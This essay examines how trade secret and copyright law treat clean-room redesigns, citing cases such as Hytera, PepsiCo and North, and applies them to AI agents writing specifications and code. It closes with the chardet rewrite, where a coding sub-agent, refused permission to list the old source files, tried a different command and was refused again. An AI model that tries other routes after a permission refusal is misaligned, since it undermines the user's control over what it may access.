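In a copyright clean room, the reviewer may let ideas through. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book on accounting protected its text but not the accounting method it described. A trade secret, however, can be the method itself, so a specification that would be suitable for a BIOS could reveal the whole secret in a case like A's.

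Suppose the firm's agent, having read A's notes, writes a specification for B's charger and two reviewers check it:

| Line in the specification | Copyright reviewer | Trade secret reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence copied from A's notes | Removes it | Removes it |
| "Reduce the current at 43°C" | Usually keeps it | Removes it unless it has an independent source |
| "Don't bother testing the cheaper sensor" | Usually keeps it | Removes it if the advice comes from A's tests |
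| "The charger must fit B's existing case" | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The advice about the sensor would save B's engineers a failed experiment, and that alone can be a problem. The Sedona Conference cites *Oakwood Labs v. Thanoo*, in which a federal appeals court said that using a trade secret includes using it to assist or speed up research.

Sedona's standard is that the specification must not contain the protected information, refer to it, derive from it or use it in any other way. This is hard to reconcile with having the exposed team write the specification. People who have read A's notes know which questions matter, and that knowledge will affect what they include even if they leave out every number.

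One safeguard in the commentary is to link each requirement directly to public information or to know-how that the company had already documented. This would catch a bare "43°C" with no source, but not an exposed engineer who already knows the answer and looks for a public document that agrees with it. If five datasheets recommend thresholds between 41°C and 46°C, and the engineer picks the one that says 43°C because of A's tests, the specification cites a public source but still derives from A's notes. The company's own records are better evidence if they date from before it received the notes, since A's tests cannot have influenced them.

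*A Gold Standard for Clean Room Development* (Zeidman, 2023) lists several situations in which companies need to keep someone else's information out of a new product. One is when a business relationship ends and a company designs a replacement for its former partner's product. Another is when a court finds misappropriation and orders a redesign; Hytera redesigned its radios after its dispute with Motorola. In these cases the new product often has to do the same job as the old one, and the company may need someone who knows the old product to describe that job.

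B's charger doesn't have to be compatible with anything of A's, so the firm can have someone who has never read A's notes write the specification from B's requirements and public datasheets. Someone who has read the notes might still check the specification for A's information, but they would need to be careful about how they reported what they found. If they crossed out only 43°C, the clean team would learn which number mattered to A.

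## What trade secret cases accept as proof

If A sues over the 43°C cut-off, it will probably claim misappropriation of trade secrets, because copyright doesn't protect a temperature. US courts have been deciding for decades whether a changed product is still derived from someone else's secret. They seldom have a witness who saw the defendant use the secret, so they look at how similar the products are, how the defendant developed the new one and how long that took.

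The most detailed recent example is a dispute between Motorola and Hytera, a Chinese company that also makes two-way radios. Hytera said it had redesigned its radios in a clean room. Judge Martha Pacold of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois examined that clean room team by team in her *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) and was not persuaded.

### What A would have to prove

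A would probably sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under the Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. A's test notes probably qualify. The 43°C figure alone may not, because public datasheets recommend similar thresholds. Once A's charger is on sale, anyone can also buy one, warm the battery and see when the current drops.

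A might do better to claim a combination. Courts protect compilation trade secrets, in which every part is public but the parts together give the owner an advantage. Motorola relied mainly on this theory. A could claim the threshold, the choice of sensor and the rule for nearly empty batteries as a set. That would also make its case easier to prove, because an independent designer might well match one but probably not all three.

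A also has to show misappropriation, which can mean acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, or disclosing or using it without consent. The firm got the notes legitimately, so A's claim depends on how the firm used them. Someone who receives a secret under a duty to limit its use can be liable for going beyond those limits. B would be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that its design drew on A's secret and that the firm had no right to use it.

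In the Hytera case, a US appeals court held in 2024 that "use" of a trade secret covers any exploitation that is likely to injure the owner or enrich the defendant. According to the decision's headnotes in the Federal Reporter, this includes relying on the secret to speed up research, as in *Oakwood Labs*.

This is close to the counterfactual definition of derivation, but not identical. If the agent writes 45 only to avoid disclosing A's 43, the output derives from the notes, yet it is hard to see how the firm has exploited them. A deployer that could show that an output didn't derive from the confidential information would have a complete answer to a claim of use, but failing to show this doesn't mean it has broken the law.

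The Act expressly allows independent derivation and reverse engineering. A trade secret, unlike a patent, doesn't stop anyone else from making the same discovery. B's engineers may use the 43°C figure freely if they actually found it in their own tests or by taking apart a charger they had bought. But if the firm took the number from A's notes and used it, it can't defend that use by showing that B could have measured it. An easy lawful way to find the number matters mainly in deciding whether it was a secret in the first place.

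It also matters who has to prove that. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports a 2026 decision in which a divided appeals court ordered a new trial between Comet Technologies and XP Power because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove that Comet's claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. On that reasoning, A would have to prove that 43°C wasn't readily available, rather than the firm having to prove that it was available from a datasheet.

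I wouldn't take much comfort from this if I were the firm. Once A has shown that the agent read the notes and that the design matches them, a jury will want to know where the number came from. A defendant who can't explain that can lose even though the burden of proof formally stays with A.

### When similarity is good evidence

Three older appeals court decisions, which Pacold discusses at length, show when a court will treat similarity as proof. They concern defendants who brought out something new while already under a court order.

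In *Syntex v. Tsuetaki* (1983), the secret was a material for contact lenses. Syntex estimated that it had spent more than a million dollars and twenty person-years developing the material and getting it approved. A court barred a former employee and his new employer from using certain chemicals, but let them ask for permission if they thought a chemical fell outside the ban. They asked to use three new compounds, and the court refused because the compounds, though not identical to the banned ones, were closely related and worked in the same way for the same purpose. It borrowed the doctrine of equivalents from patent law, which treats an imitation as the same invention if it does substantially the same thing in substantially the same way to get the same result.

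In *Motorola v. Computer Displays* (1984), some former Motorola employees had agreed to stop selling one model of display monitor and then introduced another. They had changed the shape of the chassis and moved some parts, but an expert found that 60% to 70% of the circuits were identical and the rest were equivalent. The appeals court held that the agreement covered any monitor "substantially like" the old one. It added that trade secret law protects the owner from uses "substantially derived" from the secret.

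The court also looked at how the redesign had gone. The company had changed the circuits that were easiest to change, worked in the reverse of the normal order, and gone back to the old circuits when the new ones failed. This suggested it had never intended a full redesign.

A month later, the same appeals court reached a different result in *American Can v. Mansukhani*. Mansukhani, an experienced ink chemist, had developed inks for jet printers at a company that American Can later took over. He left and sold identical inks to the same customers, and a court banned him from selling them. He then developed two new inks, which the trial judge also banned because they were functionally similar to the old ones.

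The appeals court overturned this second ban. To win the first case, American Can had limited its claim to the exact proportions, because its own patent applications had made the ingredients and rough proportions public. Any competent ink based on that public information would have been similar to American Can's. The court said the judge had to decide whether the new inks were substantially derived from the secret, rather than from public information and Mansukhani's own skill.

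Similarity is useful evidence only if independent work would probably have produced something different. Motorola's secrets ran from the architecture of its software down to individual modules, and nobody would match all of that by chance. A's 43°C is much more like the ink in *American Can*. If A claims only the number, a court that follows that case should want more evidence than a match.

### Inks developed in hours

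The trial judge held that the original order did not cover Mansukhani's new inks, but he found that Mansukhani had derived them from American Can's secrets and issued a new order banning them. He was particularly struck that Mansukhani had developed the inks in a few hours, when American Can had needed years to research and test its formulas. The appeals court agreed in 1987, noting that Mansukhani had offered no explanation for what it called a "purportedly epiphanic episode".

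How much is this inference worth when the defendant is an AI agent that does everything in hours? Suppose that a chemist who knows the secret formulas has a 50% chance of producing a working ink in an afternoon, and a chemist who doesn't has a chance of 1 in 1,000. For an agent asked to design a charger, suppose the chances of finishing in an afternoon are 95% with A's notes and 90% without them. Finishing in an afternoon then changes the odds of derivation as follows:

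- chemist: odds multiplied by 0.50 / 0.001 = 500
- agent: odds multiplied by 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

These numbers are invented, but the agent's speed would be nearly worthless as evidence with any plausible numbers. The firm can't defend itself by showing that the agent worked slowly either, because an agent that takes all day may still have relied on the notes.

Some work still can't be hurried, though. If A found its threshold by charging and discharging batteries for a year, an agent can't repeat that in an afternoon. So A should ask which experiments the firm would have needed and whether anyone ran them. If the agent chose the more expensive sensor when no datasheet compares the two and neither the firm nor B tested them, the missing test is evidence of derivation, just as Mansukhani's missing years were. The argument would fail for 43°C, because the firm could point to the datasheet.

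### Hytera's clean room

Hytera hired three Motorola engineers in 2007 and 2008 after failing for years to produce a working prototype of a digital radio. Two of them brought more than 10,000 documents, including source code. In 2020, a jury found for Motorola after deliberating for about two hours, and Hytera didn't contest its liability on appeal. The trial judge, Charles Norgle, declined to ban the radios, partly because of the pandemic. Instead he ordered Hytera to pay a royalty of $80.32 on each radio and $378.16 on each repeater, a device that passes signals on to other radios.

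Shortly after the verdict, Hytera started work on a replacement called the H-Series. The redesign took about 18 months and involved around 100 Hytera engineers. When the radios came out in the United States in late 2021, company representatives said Hytera had redesigned them "from the ground up" in a clean room.

That was not true. Hytera started from Gen 2, unreleased code it had written for a newer chip. Andy Grimmett, an expert witness for Hytera at the trial who helped lead the redesign, admitted that Gen 2 was "not clean" and that Motorola's secrets had influenced it. He kept it because it also contained a lot of Hytera's own software, which Motorola had never complained about. This made business sense, but it meant that the clean room covered only part of the product.

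Grimmett and Cameron McDonald, an outside consultant, went through the trial record and decided which parts of each module belonged to Motorola. If they thought a part had to go, Hytera deleted it or replaced it with open-source or other third-party software. Only when neither was possible did a clean team write a replacement. Hytera had four official teams, plus an informal one for the cleanup:

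| Team | Job | Exposure to Motorola's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and external review | Decide what to change and check the results | Led by Grimmett and McDonald, who had studied the trial record |
| Specification | Write requirements for new modules | Included engineers who had worked on the old radios |
| Development | Write the new modules | Isolated from those engineers |
| Integration and testing | Assemble the finished code | Included engineers from the old radios |
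| Cleanup (informal) | Delete old code and fit third-party software in its place | Included engineers from the old radios |

Only the development team worked in anything like a true clean room, and people who knew the old code wrote that team's instructions. Hytera told the specification team not to rely on confidential information they might remember. Pacold accepted that a clean room needs some people who know the old code to work out what to avoid, but objected that Hytera hadn't kept them out of the new work. One engineer who wrote many of the specifications had earlier written study notes on the architecture of the infringing radios. The cleanup team was supposed to remove code, but it also wrote new code because the third-party modules didn't fit without it.

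The original Gen 2 code and documents that reflected Motorola's secrets stayed on a server throughout the redesign, and members of the cleanup, specification and integration teams could access it. How much they read is less clear. Motorola's expert had counted documents that matched search terms, and Pacold conceded that the full extent of the teams' access remained uncertain. Better records might have let either side settle this.

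The reviewers could not make up for these weaknesses. McDonald wasn't on site and said he saw only the end product. He and Grimmett had told Hytera to quarantine one of the testing documents from the trial, but similar test settings appeared in an H-Series document. Grimmett acknowledged that the teams had apparently failed to remove some of the information.

### What Hytera changed and what it kept

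By Hytera's count, the redesign removed more than 500,000 of Gen 2's 1.3 million lines and added more than 300,000. This implies that the finished code had about 1.1 million lines, of which roughly 800,000, or 73%, came from Gen 2. Many of those lines were presumably Hytera's own. The deletion count is hard to interpret because some of the deleted lines were only revision history, a record of past edits that doesn't affect how a radio works.

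Some of the changes were substantial. Hytera said it had replaced two modules, which connected different layers of the software, with a single new one written entirely by the clean team. It launched the radios without voice-operated transmission, one of the features in dispute, and later added the feature back using code from the same team.

Steven Wicker, Motorola's paid expert witness, said other changes were cosmetic. Engineers had renamed functions, changed prefixes and moved code from a header into the main file. They had also "flattened" some data structures, turning nested structures into simpler, table-like ones that held the same information. Wicker called this an attempt to hide the use of the old code. Pacold found him credible and largely adopted his account.

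Hytera also didn't rewrite many of the secrets. A planning spreadsheet from March 2020 listed eight that needed no rewriting, including the overall architecture, the protocol stack (the layered software that handles communication) and "All Code". Hytera replied that the spreadsheet dated from the first week of the project and didn't show what happened later. Grimmett was a poor witness on this point. He had testified at the trial that none of the information Motorola claimed was a trade secret, and the jury disagreed. He said he had set that view aside for the redesign, but he never put his new analysis in writing, so the judge could assess it only from his recommendations.

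### What the judge had to decide

Motorola had asked the court to hold Hytera in contempt for selling H-Series radios without paying the royalty. Pacold therefore had to decide whether the H-Series was substantially like the radios that the royalty order covered, a narrower question than whether it used Motorola's secrets. Contempt requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case.

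Hytera had a serious defence. The royalty order listed products by model number, and the H-Series wasn't on the list. Motorola had asked Norgle to add it in 2022, but he refused because no court had examined those radios. He also said Motorola was improperly trying to make Hytera prove it hadn't used the secrets. Hytera (2024) argued that contempt was meant for products with trivial changes, and that a dispute over a real redesign should go to a new jury trial. It said it had modified or replaced every module named in Motorola's accusations.

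At that stage, Wicker had seen only the compiled H-Series files, which people can't read as source code, and had found the same file names as in the old radios. Hytera answered that engineers can rewrite a file without renaming it, citing a module called HAL, which it had replaced with open-source software. It also argued that evidence about the clean room was irrelevant because a contempt case compares only the products.

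Pacold rejected these arguments after Motorola had examined the source code. She wrote that Norgle had seen no evidence about the H-Series when he left it off the list, and that an order limited to identical products would be easy to evade. Following *Computer Displays*, she treated the redesign process as evidence of whether the products were alike. She found that the H-Series radios were substantially like the old ones and substantially derived from Motorola's secrets. She ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest.

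Her reasoning about the new code matters most for AI agents. She wrote that even where Hytera had found a different solution, it had relied on Motorola's secrets to know which problems needed solving. An agent that has read A's notes has the same advantage, and rewriting its output doesn't remove that advantage.

Her argument from speed is weaker. An expert for Motorola called 18 months "very aggressive" and expected an independent project to take at least as long as Motorola's had. But Hytera had been selling digital radios for a decade and had plenty of its own code, so it may have needed less time than Motorola did. I'm also not convinced by her suggestion that Hytera would have had no reason to seek a ruling in China if it believed in its redesign. It might have sought one anyway, although hiding the case from Motorola and the court for more than a year looks bad.

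The firm's position is better than Hytera's in two respects. No court has found the firm liable for anything, whereas Hytera was already under an order and had to avoid even coming close to violating it. A's secret is also much narrower than Motorola's, so B's charger could have been built on less secret material.

### The appeal

Hytera appealed. According to Motorola Solutions' *Commitments and Contingencies*, the district court later added $31 million in royalties, and the appeal doesn't automatically suspend the duty to pay. Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign* reports that the appeals judges seemed unsure at a 2026 hearing that the royalty order entitled Motorola to this money. Motorola Solutions (2026) described the ruling as still under appeal in its report for the quarter ending July 4, 2026.

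If Hytera wins because the royalty order didn't cover the H-Series, that won't establish that the radios are free of Motorola's secrets. Motorola could still bring a new case, and the evidence about the teams and the server would matter at least as much there.

European law uses a different test. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, goods are infringing if their design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. A court can therefore ask what the product gained from the secret without first deciding how much it resembles an older product. This could help A if its notes saved B a year of tests, but a change from 46°C to 44°C might not be a significant benefit.

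### Waymo v. Uber

A single new employee can raise the same problem. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber in 2017 over Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before leaving. Uber bought the start-up he then founded, but maintained that the files had never reached its servers.

In May 2017, Judge William Alsup found evidence that at least some of the information had made its way into Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensors that help a car detect its surroundings. He also thought Waymo had overreached by claiming general engineering principles as its own. He ordered Uber to keep Levandowski off lidar work and to trace everyone who had seen any part of the files or heard any of their contents in conversation.

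Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so no jury decided whether Uber had used the secrets. Uber gave Waymo a stake of about 0.34% and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information. An independent expert was to check Uber's software. In 2019, more than two years after firing Levandowski, Uber disclosed that the expert had found problems with some of the software's functions, and that Uber might have to pay for a licence or change the design.

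## How law treats people who have already seen the secret

Taking Levandowski off lidar work meant the court didn't have to check what knowledge he was using in each design. Courts and regulators have faced the same problem when an executive joins a competitor, a lawyer reads the other side's technical documents, a witness watches the defendant testify on television, or a company director wants to sell shares. These people can't unlearn what they know, and even an honest one may be unable to say whether it affected a decision.

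### Inevitable disclosure

In 1994, William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California. He knew the company's plans for the coming year, including its prices and the markets where it meant to spend more to compete with rivals. Then he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which made Gatorade and was about to sell Snapple too. As Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) notes, Redmond had signed a confidentiality agreement with PepsiCo but no agreement not to compete.

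Redmond hadn't started his new job, so PepsiCo couldn't show that he had used its secrets. It argued instead that he would be unable to avoid using them. The trial judge kept him out of the job until the end of May 1995, and a federal appeals court upheld the order. According to the appeals court's opinion (reproduced in the World Intellectual Property Organization's database of judgments), an employer can win by showing that a former employee's new job will inevitably lead them to rely on the employer's secrets. The trial judge had concluded that Redmond would do so unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information".

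Quaker answered that PepsiCo's plans were useless to it because it distributed its drinks in a completely different way. The appeals court replied that the danger was that Quaker could anticipate PepsiCo's prices and promotions, not that it would copy them. Quaker was like a team that had hired an opponent's player along with his playbook. A later comparison of the two companies' plans might have found nothing in common.

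The old employer still has the burden of proof, but it must prove future misuse rather than past misuse. Showing that a former employee knows secrets and has taken a similar job is not enough. The court approved of an earlier decision that dismissed a complaint because it alleged only that former employees could misuse secrets and that their old company feared they would. Redmond's dishonesty also counted against him. He had told PepsiCo colleagues that he was leaning "60/40" towards the new job when he had already accepted it, and the trial judge pointed out that the only practical check on him at Quaker would be his own word.

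FindLaw's *Ways to Keep Trade Secret Litigation From Becoming Inevitable* criticises the inevitable disclosure doctrine because courts have granted relief without any showing that someone misappropriated or disclosed a secret. California rejects the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a case about a sales executive who had moved between two lock makers, a California appeals court held that it gives an employer a non-compete agreement that the employee never signed. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also limits the doctrine by requiring that any conditions a federal court puts on someone's new job be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The law firm Epstein Becker Green says the doctrine has been less common than people expected after the PepsiCo case.

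### Patent prosecution bars

Patent prosecution means applying for a patent and negotiating its wording with the patent office. In a patent lawsuit, each side's lawyers may read the other's confidential technical documents. A lawyer who also handles the client's patent applications could then reword a pending application to cover a product the opponent hasn't released yet. A prosecution bar stops lawyers who have read such documents from prosecuting patents, usually for a fixed period.

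Court orders already forbid these lawyers to use the documents for anything except the lawsuit. The prosecution bar exists because they might still use them for other work without noticing. Law360's *Patent Prosecution Bars* (2013) describes the concern as improper use, "albeit unknowingly".

The leading case is *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010). Courthouse News reports that Island Intellectual Property had sued the bank over patents on a way of moving customers' deposits between accounts. The bank feared that Island's lawyers would let its confidential information slip into Island's other patent work. District courts disagreed about how to handle requests to bar lawyers who had seen such information from patent prosecution. Juo and Pitman (2010) explain in *A Prosecution Bar in Patent Litigation Should Be the Exception* that some courts treated all patent prosecution as competitive, while others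 wanted evidence about what the particular lawyer did.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, repeated a remark from a 1980 decision that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned", however good the person's intentions. Its test, quoted in *The Federal Circuit Issued New Standards for Application of Patent Prosecution Bar* (2010), doesn't require either side to prove that anyone would misuse the information. The side that wants a bar must show that the bar's length, its subject and the activities it forbids reasonably reflect the risk. The side that wants an exemption must show, for each lawyer separately, that the lawyer's patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions related to the lawsuit, and that losing the lawyer would harm the client more than the risk of accidental use would harm the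 opponent.

This bar restricts the lawyer much less than the PepsiCo order restricted Redmond, since the lawyer keeps the job and can continue with the lawsuit. Whether a bar is justified also depends on what the lawyer read. The Federal Circuit thought that financial data would not normally justify a bar, but that documents about technology under development might. On that reasoning, the engineering firm could let an agent that had read A's notes prepare B's invoices, but not work on B's chargers.

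### Compelled testimony

Courts can't exclude everyone who has been exposed if those people are the only witnesses to a crime, so American criminal law makes the prosecution prove where its evidence came from.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves. The government can still compel testimony if it grants immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. They may still prosecute with other evidence. In the US Supreme Court case *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses who had refused to testify argued that this protection was too weak because prosecutors might pick up leads from the testimony in ways that nobody could identify afterwards.

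The Court responded by shifting the burden of proof to the prosecution. Once defendants show that they testified under immunity, it must prove that all its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony", so defendants don't have to rely on the prosecutors' good faith. This is probably as close as American law comes to requiring proof of non-derivation.

The case of Oliver North, a former White House aide, shows how hard that proof can be. In July 1987, North testified to Congress under immunity for six days, live on national television, about secret arms sales to Iran. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating him, had anticipated the problem. *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, a chapter of Walsh's final report, describes how his office "canned" potential witnesses' statements, as the lawyers called it, by recording them before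 the broadcasts and filing them with the court under seal. The staff also tried to avoid hearing North's testimony, and kept a file of the times any of them were exposed to it.

Sealing a witness's statement early lets the prosecution show that nobody has rewritten it since. If the witness described a meeting in a sealed May statement and gave the same description at the trial, North's testimony in July can't have been the source. Similarly, a draft of B's charger with a 43°C threshold, saved before A's notes arrived, would show that the engineering firm didn't get the threshold from those notes.

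In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit set aside North's jury convictions on three counts. The trial judge had checked that prosecutors found their witnesses independently, but not whether North's testimony to Congress had affected what those witnesses said. Several officials had studied that testimony to prepare their bosses or colleagues. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, had testified to Congress before North did. After North's appearance, McFarlane asked to come back, revised his account and apparently remembered things he had not mentioned the first time.

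The appeals court held that refreshing a witness's memory with North's testimony counts as using it, even if the witness tells the truth. Prosecutors had told witnesses to leave out anything they had learned from North, but the court didn't think people could filter every answer that way. Hytera gave much the same instruction to the exposed engineers who wrote its specifications.

The trial judge would have to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecution could succeed by showing that a witness had never been exposed, or that the testimony contained nothing beyond the canned statement. The court later suggested there might be other ways, but Walsh decided the task was too difficult and dropped the case.

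The trial judge in the case of John Poindexter, North's former superior, had been more careful. He compared the witnesses' expected testimony with their canned statements and held a hearing for five witnesses whose evidence these precautions didn't cover. One of them, North, said he could no longer separate his own memories from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. The judge thought he was lying and let him testify. In *United States v. Poindexter*, the D.C. Circuit reversed all the convictions because the prosecution hadn't shown that it made no use of Poindexter's testimony. As *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* explains, the court held that North's lie about his memory didn't prove that Poindexter's testimony had left it unaffected.

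Patricia Wald, who dissented in North's case, objected that his lawyers couldn't point to a single example of tainted testimony. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a refreshed memory may look exactly like an ordinary one, and *Kastigar* was meant to spare the defendant from having to find an example. Walsh made the better objection that, under these rulings, a friend of the defendant can avoid giving evidence by watching the immunised testimony and then claiming they can't forget it.

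Documents can be tainted too. After guards from the security company Blackwater shot civilians in Baghdad in 2007, a trial judge found that exposure to the defendants' compelled statements had tainted another guard's written journal, according to the D.C. Circuit (2011). The appeals court revived the prosecution because the judge had excluded all of some witnesses' evidence when perhaps only parts of it were tainted. The firm would similarly have to separate the tainted parts of any notes its agent wrote after reading A's file from the rest.

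### Insider trading

Harvey Pegram was a founder and director of Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer. On September 14, 1989, he attended a board meeting at which, according to the revised minutes, the directors heard that the company's largest customer might leave. Within two weeks, he sold 20,000 of his roughly 870,000 shares. The share price fell when the news came out. Pegram said he had planned the sale before the meeting to buy a truck for his son's business, and his stockbroker confirmed that they had discussed it on September 1.

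The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, argued that a director who knows something important that the public doesn't may not trade, so it didn't matter why Pegram sold. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Richard F. Adler* (1998) and held that the SEC had to prove that Pegram used the information. The court worried that a ban based on possession alone would catch trades that involved no fraud. But it said that trading while in possession of such information creates a strong inference of use, which the trader can try to rebut.

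Pegram had strong evidence of a plan to sell, but the court still left the question to a jury, because the news might have hastened the sale or changed the price he would accept. The same problem arose over a sale in 1992, after Pegram had left the company. He phoned a director the morning after the board learned of a possible fraud, and fourteen minutes after that call began, his wife phoned their broker to sell 50,000 shares. The couple had evidence of an earlier plan, including tax calculations from August, but it didn't explain the timing well enough to settle the case.

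In 2000, the SEC replaced this inquiry with Rule 10b5-1. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, a trade is "on the basis of" the information if the trader was aware of it when trading. The trader must then prove a defence. One defence is that, before learning the information, the trader had made a binding contract, instructed someone else to trade or adopted a written plan. The contract, instruction or plan must fix the amount, price and date, set them by a formula or computer program, or leave the trader no further influence over the trade. When it proposed the rule, the SEC said that in such cases it would be "clear that the trader did not use the information".

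A plan helps only if the trader sticks to it. Changing the amount, price or timing counts as adopting a new plan, and by then the trader may know the secret. People can also write a plan just after hearing bad news and pretend they wrote it earlier. The SEC added waiting periods in 2022 in response to concerns about abuse. Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days before the first trade, and most other people must wait 30 days.

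A company has another defence. A bank's lending department may know that a client is in trouble while its traders are selling that client's shares. To use this defence, the bank must show that the person who decided to sell didn't know this, and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent illegal trading, such as an information barrier that keeps the secret from its traders. The engineering firm couldn't make an equivalent argument, because the same agent read A's notes and designed B's charger.

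### Exposure and timing

Nobody can observe whether Redmond would have used PepsiCo's plans or whether McFarlane's memory was his own, so judges and regulators rely on facts they can check, such as who had access to the information and what those people had already decided. Judges can exclude a lawyer who has seen the secret because the client can hire another one, but a witness can't be replaced, so the prosecution has to prove that the testimony has an independent source. Traders can defend a trade by showing that they decided on it before they learned the inside information.

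In an ordinary trade secret case, A would still bear the burden of proof. But a sealed and timestamped draft from before the notes arrived would help the firm, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or memory. The draft would protect only the parts the agent left unchanged. If it gave 45°C and the agent changed that to 43°C after reading the notes, the firm would be in Pegram's position, having made a suspicious change to a real plan.

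An agent's context is easier to deal with than a person's memory because the firm can clear it. Reading A's notes doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a new session with none of A's material is like a witness who never saw North's televised testimony. The firm has to run the agent again, but nobody loses a job, so the main objection to the PepsiCo ruling doesn't apply. However, the firm must also keep out anything the agent saved after reading the notes, and a new session won't help if someone has trained the model on the notes. The engineers who write the agent's instructions may also have read them, and a new session doesn't remove what the engineers remember.

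## Clean rooms staffed by AI agents

A new session gives a company an unexposed worker in seconds, so it can staff both sides of a clean room with agents. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, writes that coding agents can do in hours a version of what used to take several teams weeks or months. The law firm Reed Smith treats it as an open question whether agents can fill both teams. The procedure would follow the human one fairly closely:

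1. The exposed agent reads the original and writes a specification.
2. A reviewer, who may be a person or a third agent, compares the specification with the original and takes out protected material.
3. The operator starts the clean agent in a new session and gives it the approved specification, public documentation and a set of tests.
4. The clean agent writes the new work. Its questions go to the reviewer, never straight to the exposed agent.
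5. Software logs what both agents read and every message that passes between them.

If the clean agent sees something it shouldn't, the operator can discard its work and start again within minutes. Few companies could afford to do this with human programmers. But agents search for information without being asked, and both agents are often the same model, so they share the same training.

### What has to be separate

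The clean agent starts with an empty context but fills it as it works. In the 43°C example, the number could get from A's notes to the agent designing B's charger by at least six routes:

| What to separate | How 43°C could get through | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent searches the disk for similar projects and finds A's folder | A separate machine that holds only B's files |
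| Network | The agent opens the notes through a connection to the firm's cloud storage | A short list of permitted public sites, and no passwords for the firm's systems |
| Retrieval index | A search for "charging threshold" returns a passage from A's notes | A new index of approved documents only |
| Memory | The agent loads a "lessons learned" note from its work for A | A new account with memory switched off |
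| Caches | The software reuses an answer it stored while the agent worked for A | Separate caches for each client |
| People | An engineer who has read the notes puts a limit of 43°C in the prompt | A prompt writer who has never seen the notes |

Leaving the passwords off the agent's machine is a much stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to look. The restrictions also have to cover sub-agents, the extra sessions an agent starts to handle parts of its task. Otherwise, a sub-agent could read A's notes and return a one-line summary, giving the main agent the secret even though it never opened the file.

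Deleting A's file may not remove its contents from the retrieval index. The index usually keeps its own copies of the file's passages, or vectors computed from them, until someone rebuilds it.

A prompt cache stores the computation for the opening part of a prompt, so that the next request with the same opening runs faster and costs less. This cache, if it works correctly, can't add A's notes to a prompt that doesn't contain them. But an operator who wants the savings might start the clean agent from a copy of the exposed agent's session, which would put the notes in the clean agent's context. Some companies also store finished answers and return one whenever a new question is similar enough, which could give B a design written for A.

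The person who prompts both agents is the hardest to separate. An engineer who has seen the confidential material can steer a design by rejecting drafts, as a manager who has seen it can in a human clean room. An agent can produce fifty revisions overnight, which gives the engineer more chances to steer. The firm could limit the number of rounds of revision and require a written reason for each rejection.

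As with a human team, the firm can leave out the exposed side and give a new agent only B's requirements and the public datasheets. If the agent's design includes 43°C, the firm can argue that the number came from the datasheets or the model's general knowledge, because the agent had no other source.

If the firm has an exposed agent compare the finished design with A's notes and the agent reports a match, it would be better to record the match and leave the number at 43. If the engineer changed it to 44 to be safe, A's notes would have influenced a design that had been free of them.

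### The chardet rewrite

One attempt to replace a program with an AI agent's help left an unusually full public record. The program was chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that lets anyone use a library but requires modified versions to keep the same terms. He withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012. It now has more than 130 million downloads a month.

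Blanchard wanted chardet in Python's standard library, but the LGPL ruled that out in 2015. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that he wrote in 2021 that there was no real way to relicense it. In February 2026 he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a replacement in five days. It was released as version 7.0.0 on March 2, according to chardet's *Changelog*. The new version kept the name and public interface and ran 41 times faster. Its MIT licence allows nearly any use, including in closed commercial software, if the copyright notice is kept.

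On March 4, Pilgrim opened a complaint titled "No right to relicense this project" on the project's GitHub page. He argued that because the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", calling the result a complete rewrite didn't release them from the LGPL. He added that using a code generator gave them no extra rights.

In his reply, which Willison quotes, Blanchard conceded that nobody had kept the people who knew the old code away from the new. But he wrote that a clean room "is a means to an end, not the end itself", and that he could measure the end directly. He had run JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names and formatting. The new code had a maximum similarity of 1.29% with the previous release and 0.64% with version 1.1. Other pairs of releases had mostly scored between 80% and 93%.

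He also said he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source code. Willison noticed that this wasn't quite right, because the published plan showed Claude consulting one of the old files. Blanchard later went through the transcripts and published a fuller list:

- **February 25:** A sub-agent tried to list the files in his local copy of the old chardet. He refused permission, it tried a different command, and he refused again. The attempts stopped when he moved the new repository to a folder further away from the old one.
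- **February 25:** He told Claude to consult three old files, which held a classification of encodings, a training script and a table of languages. He had written nearly all of their contents himself.
- **February 26:** Claude read the opening file of two old versions to see how to call their functions in a speed test.
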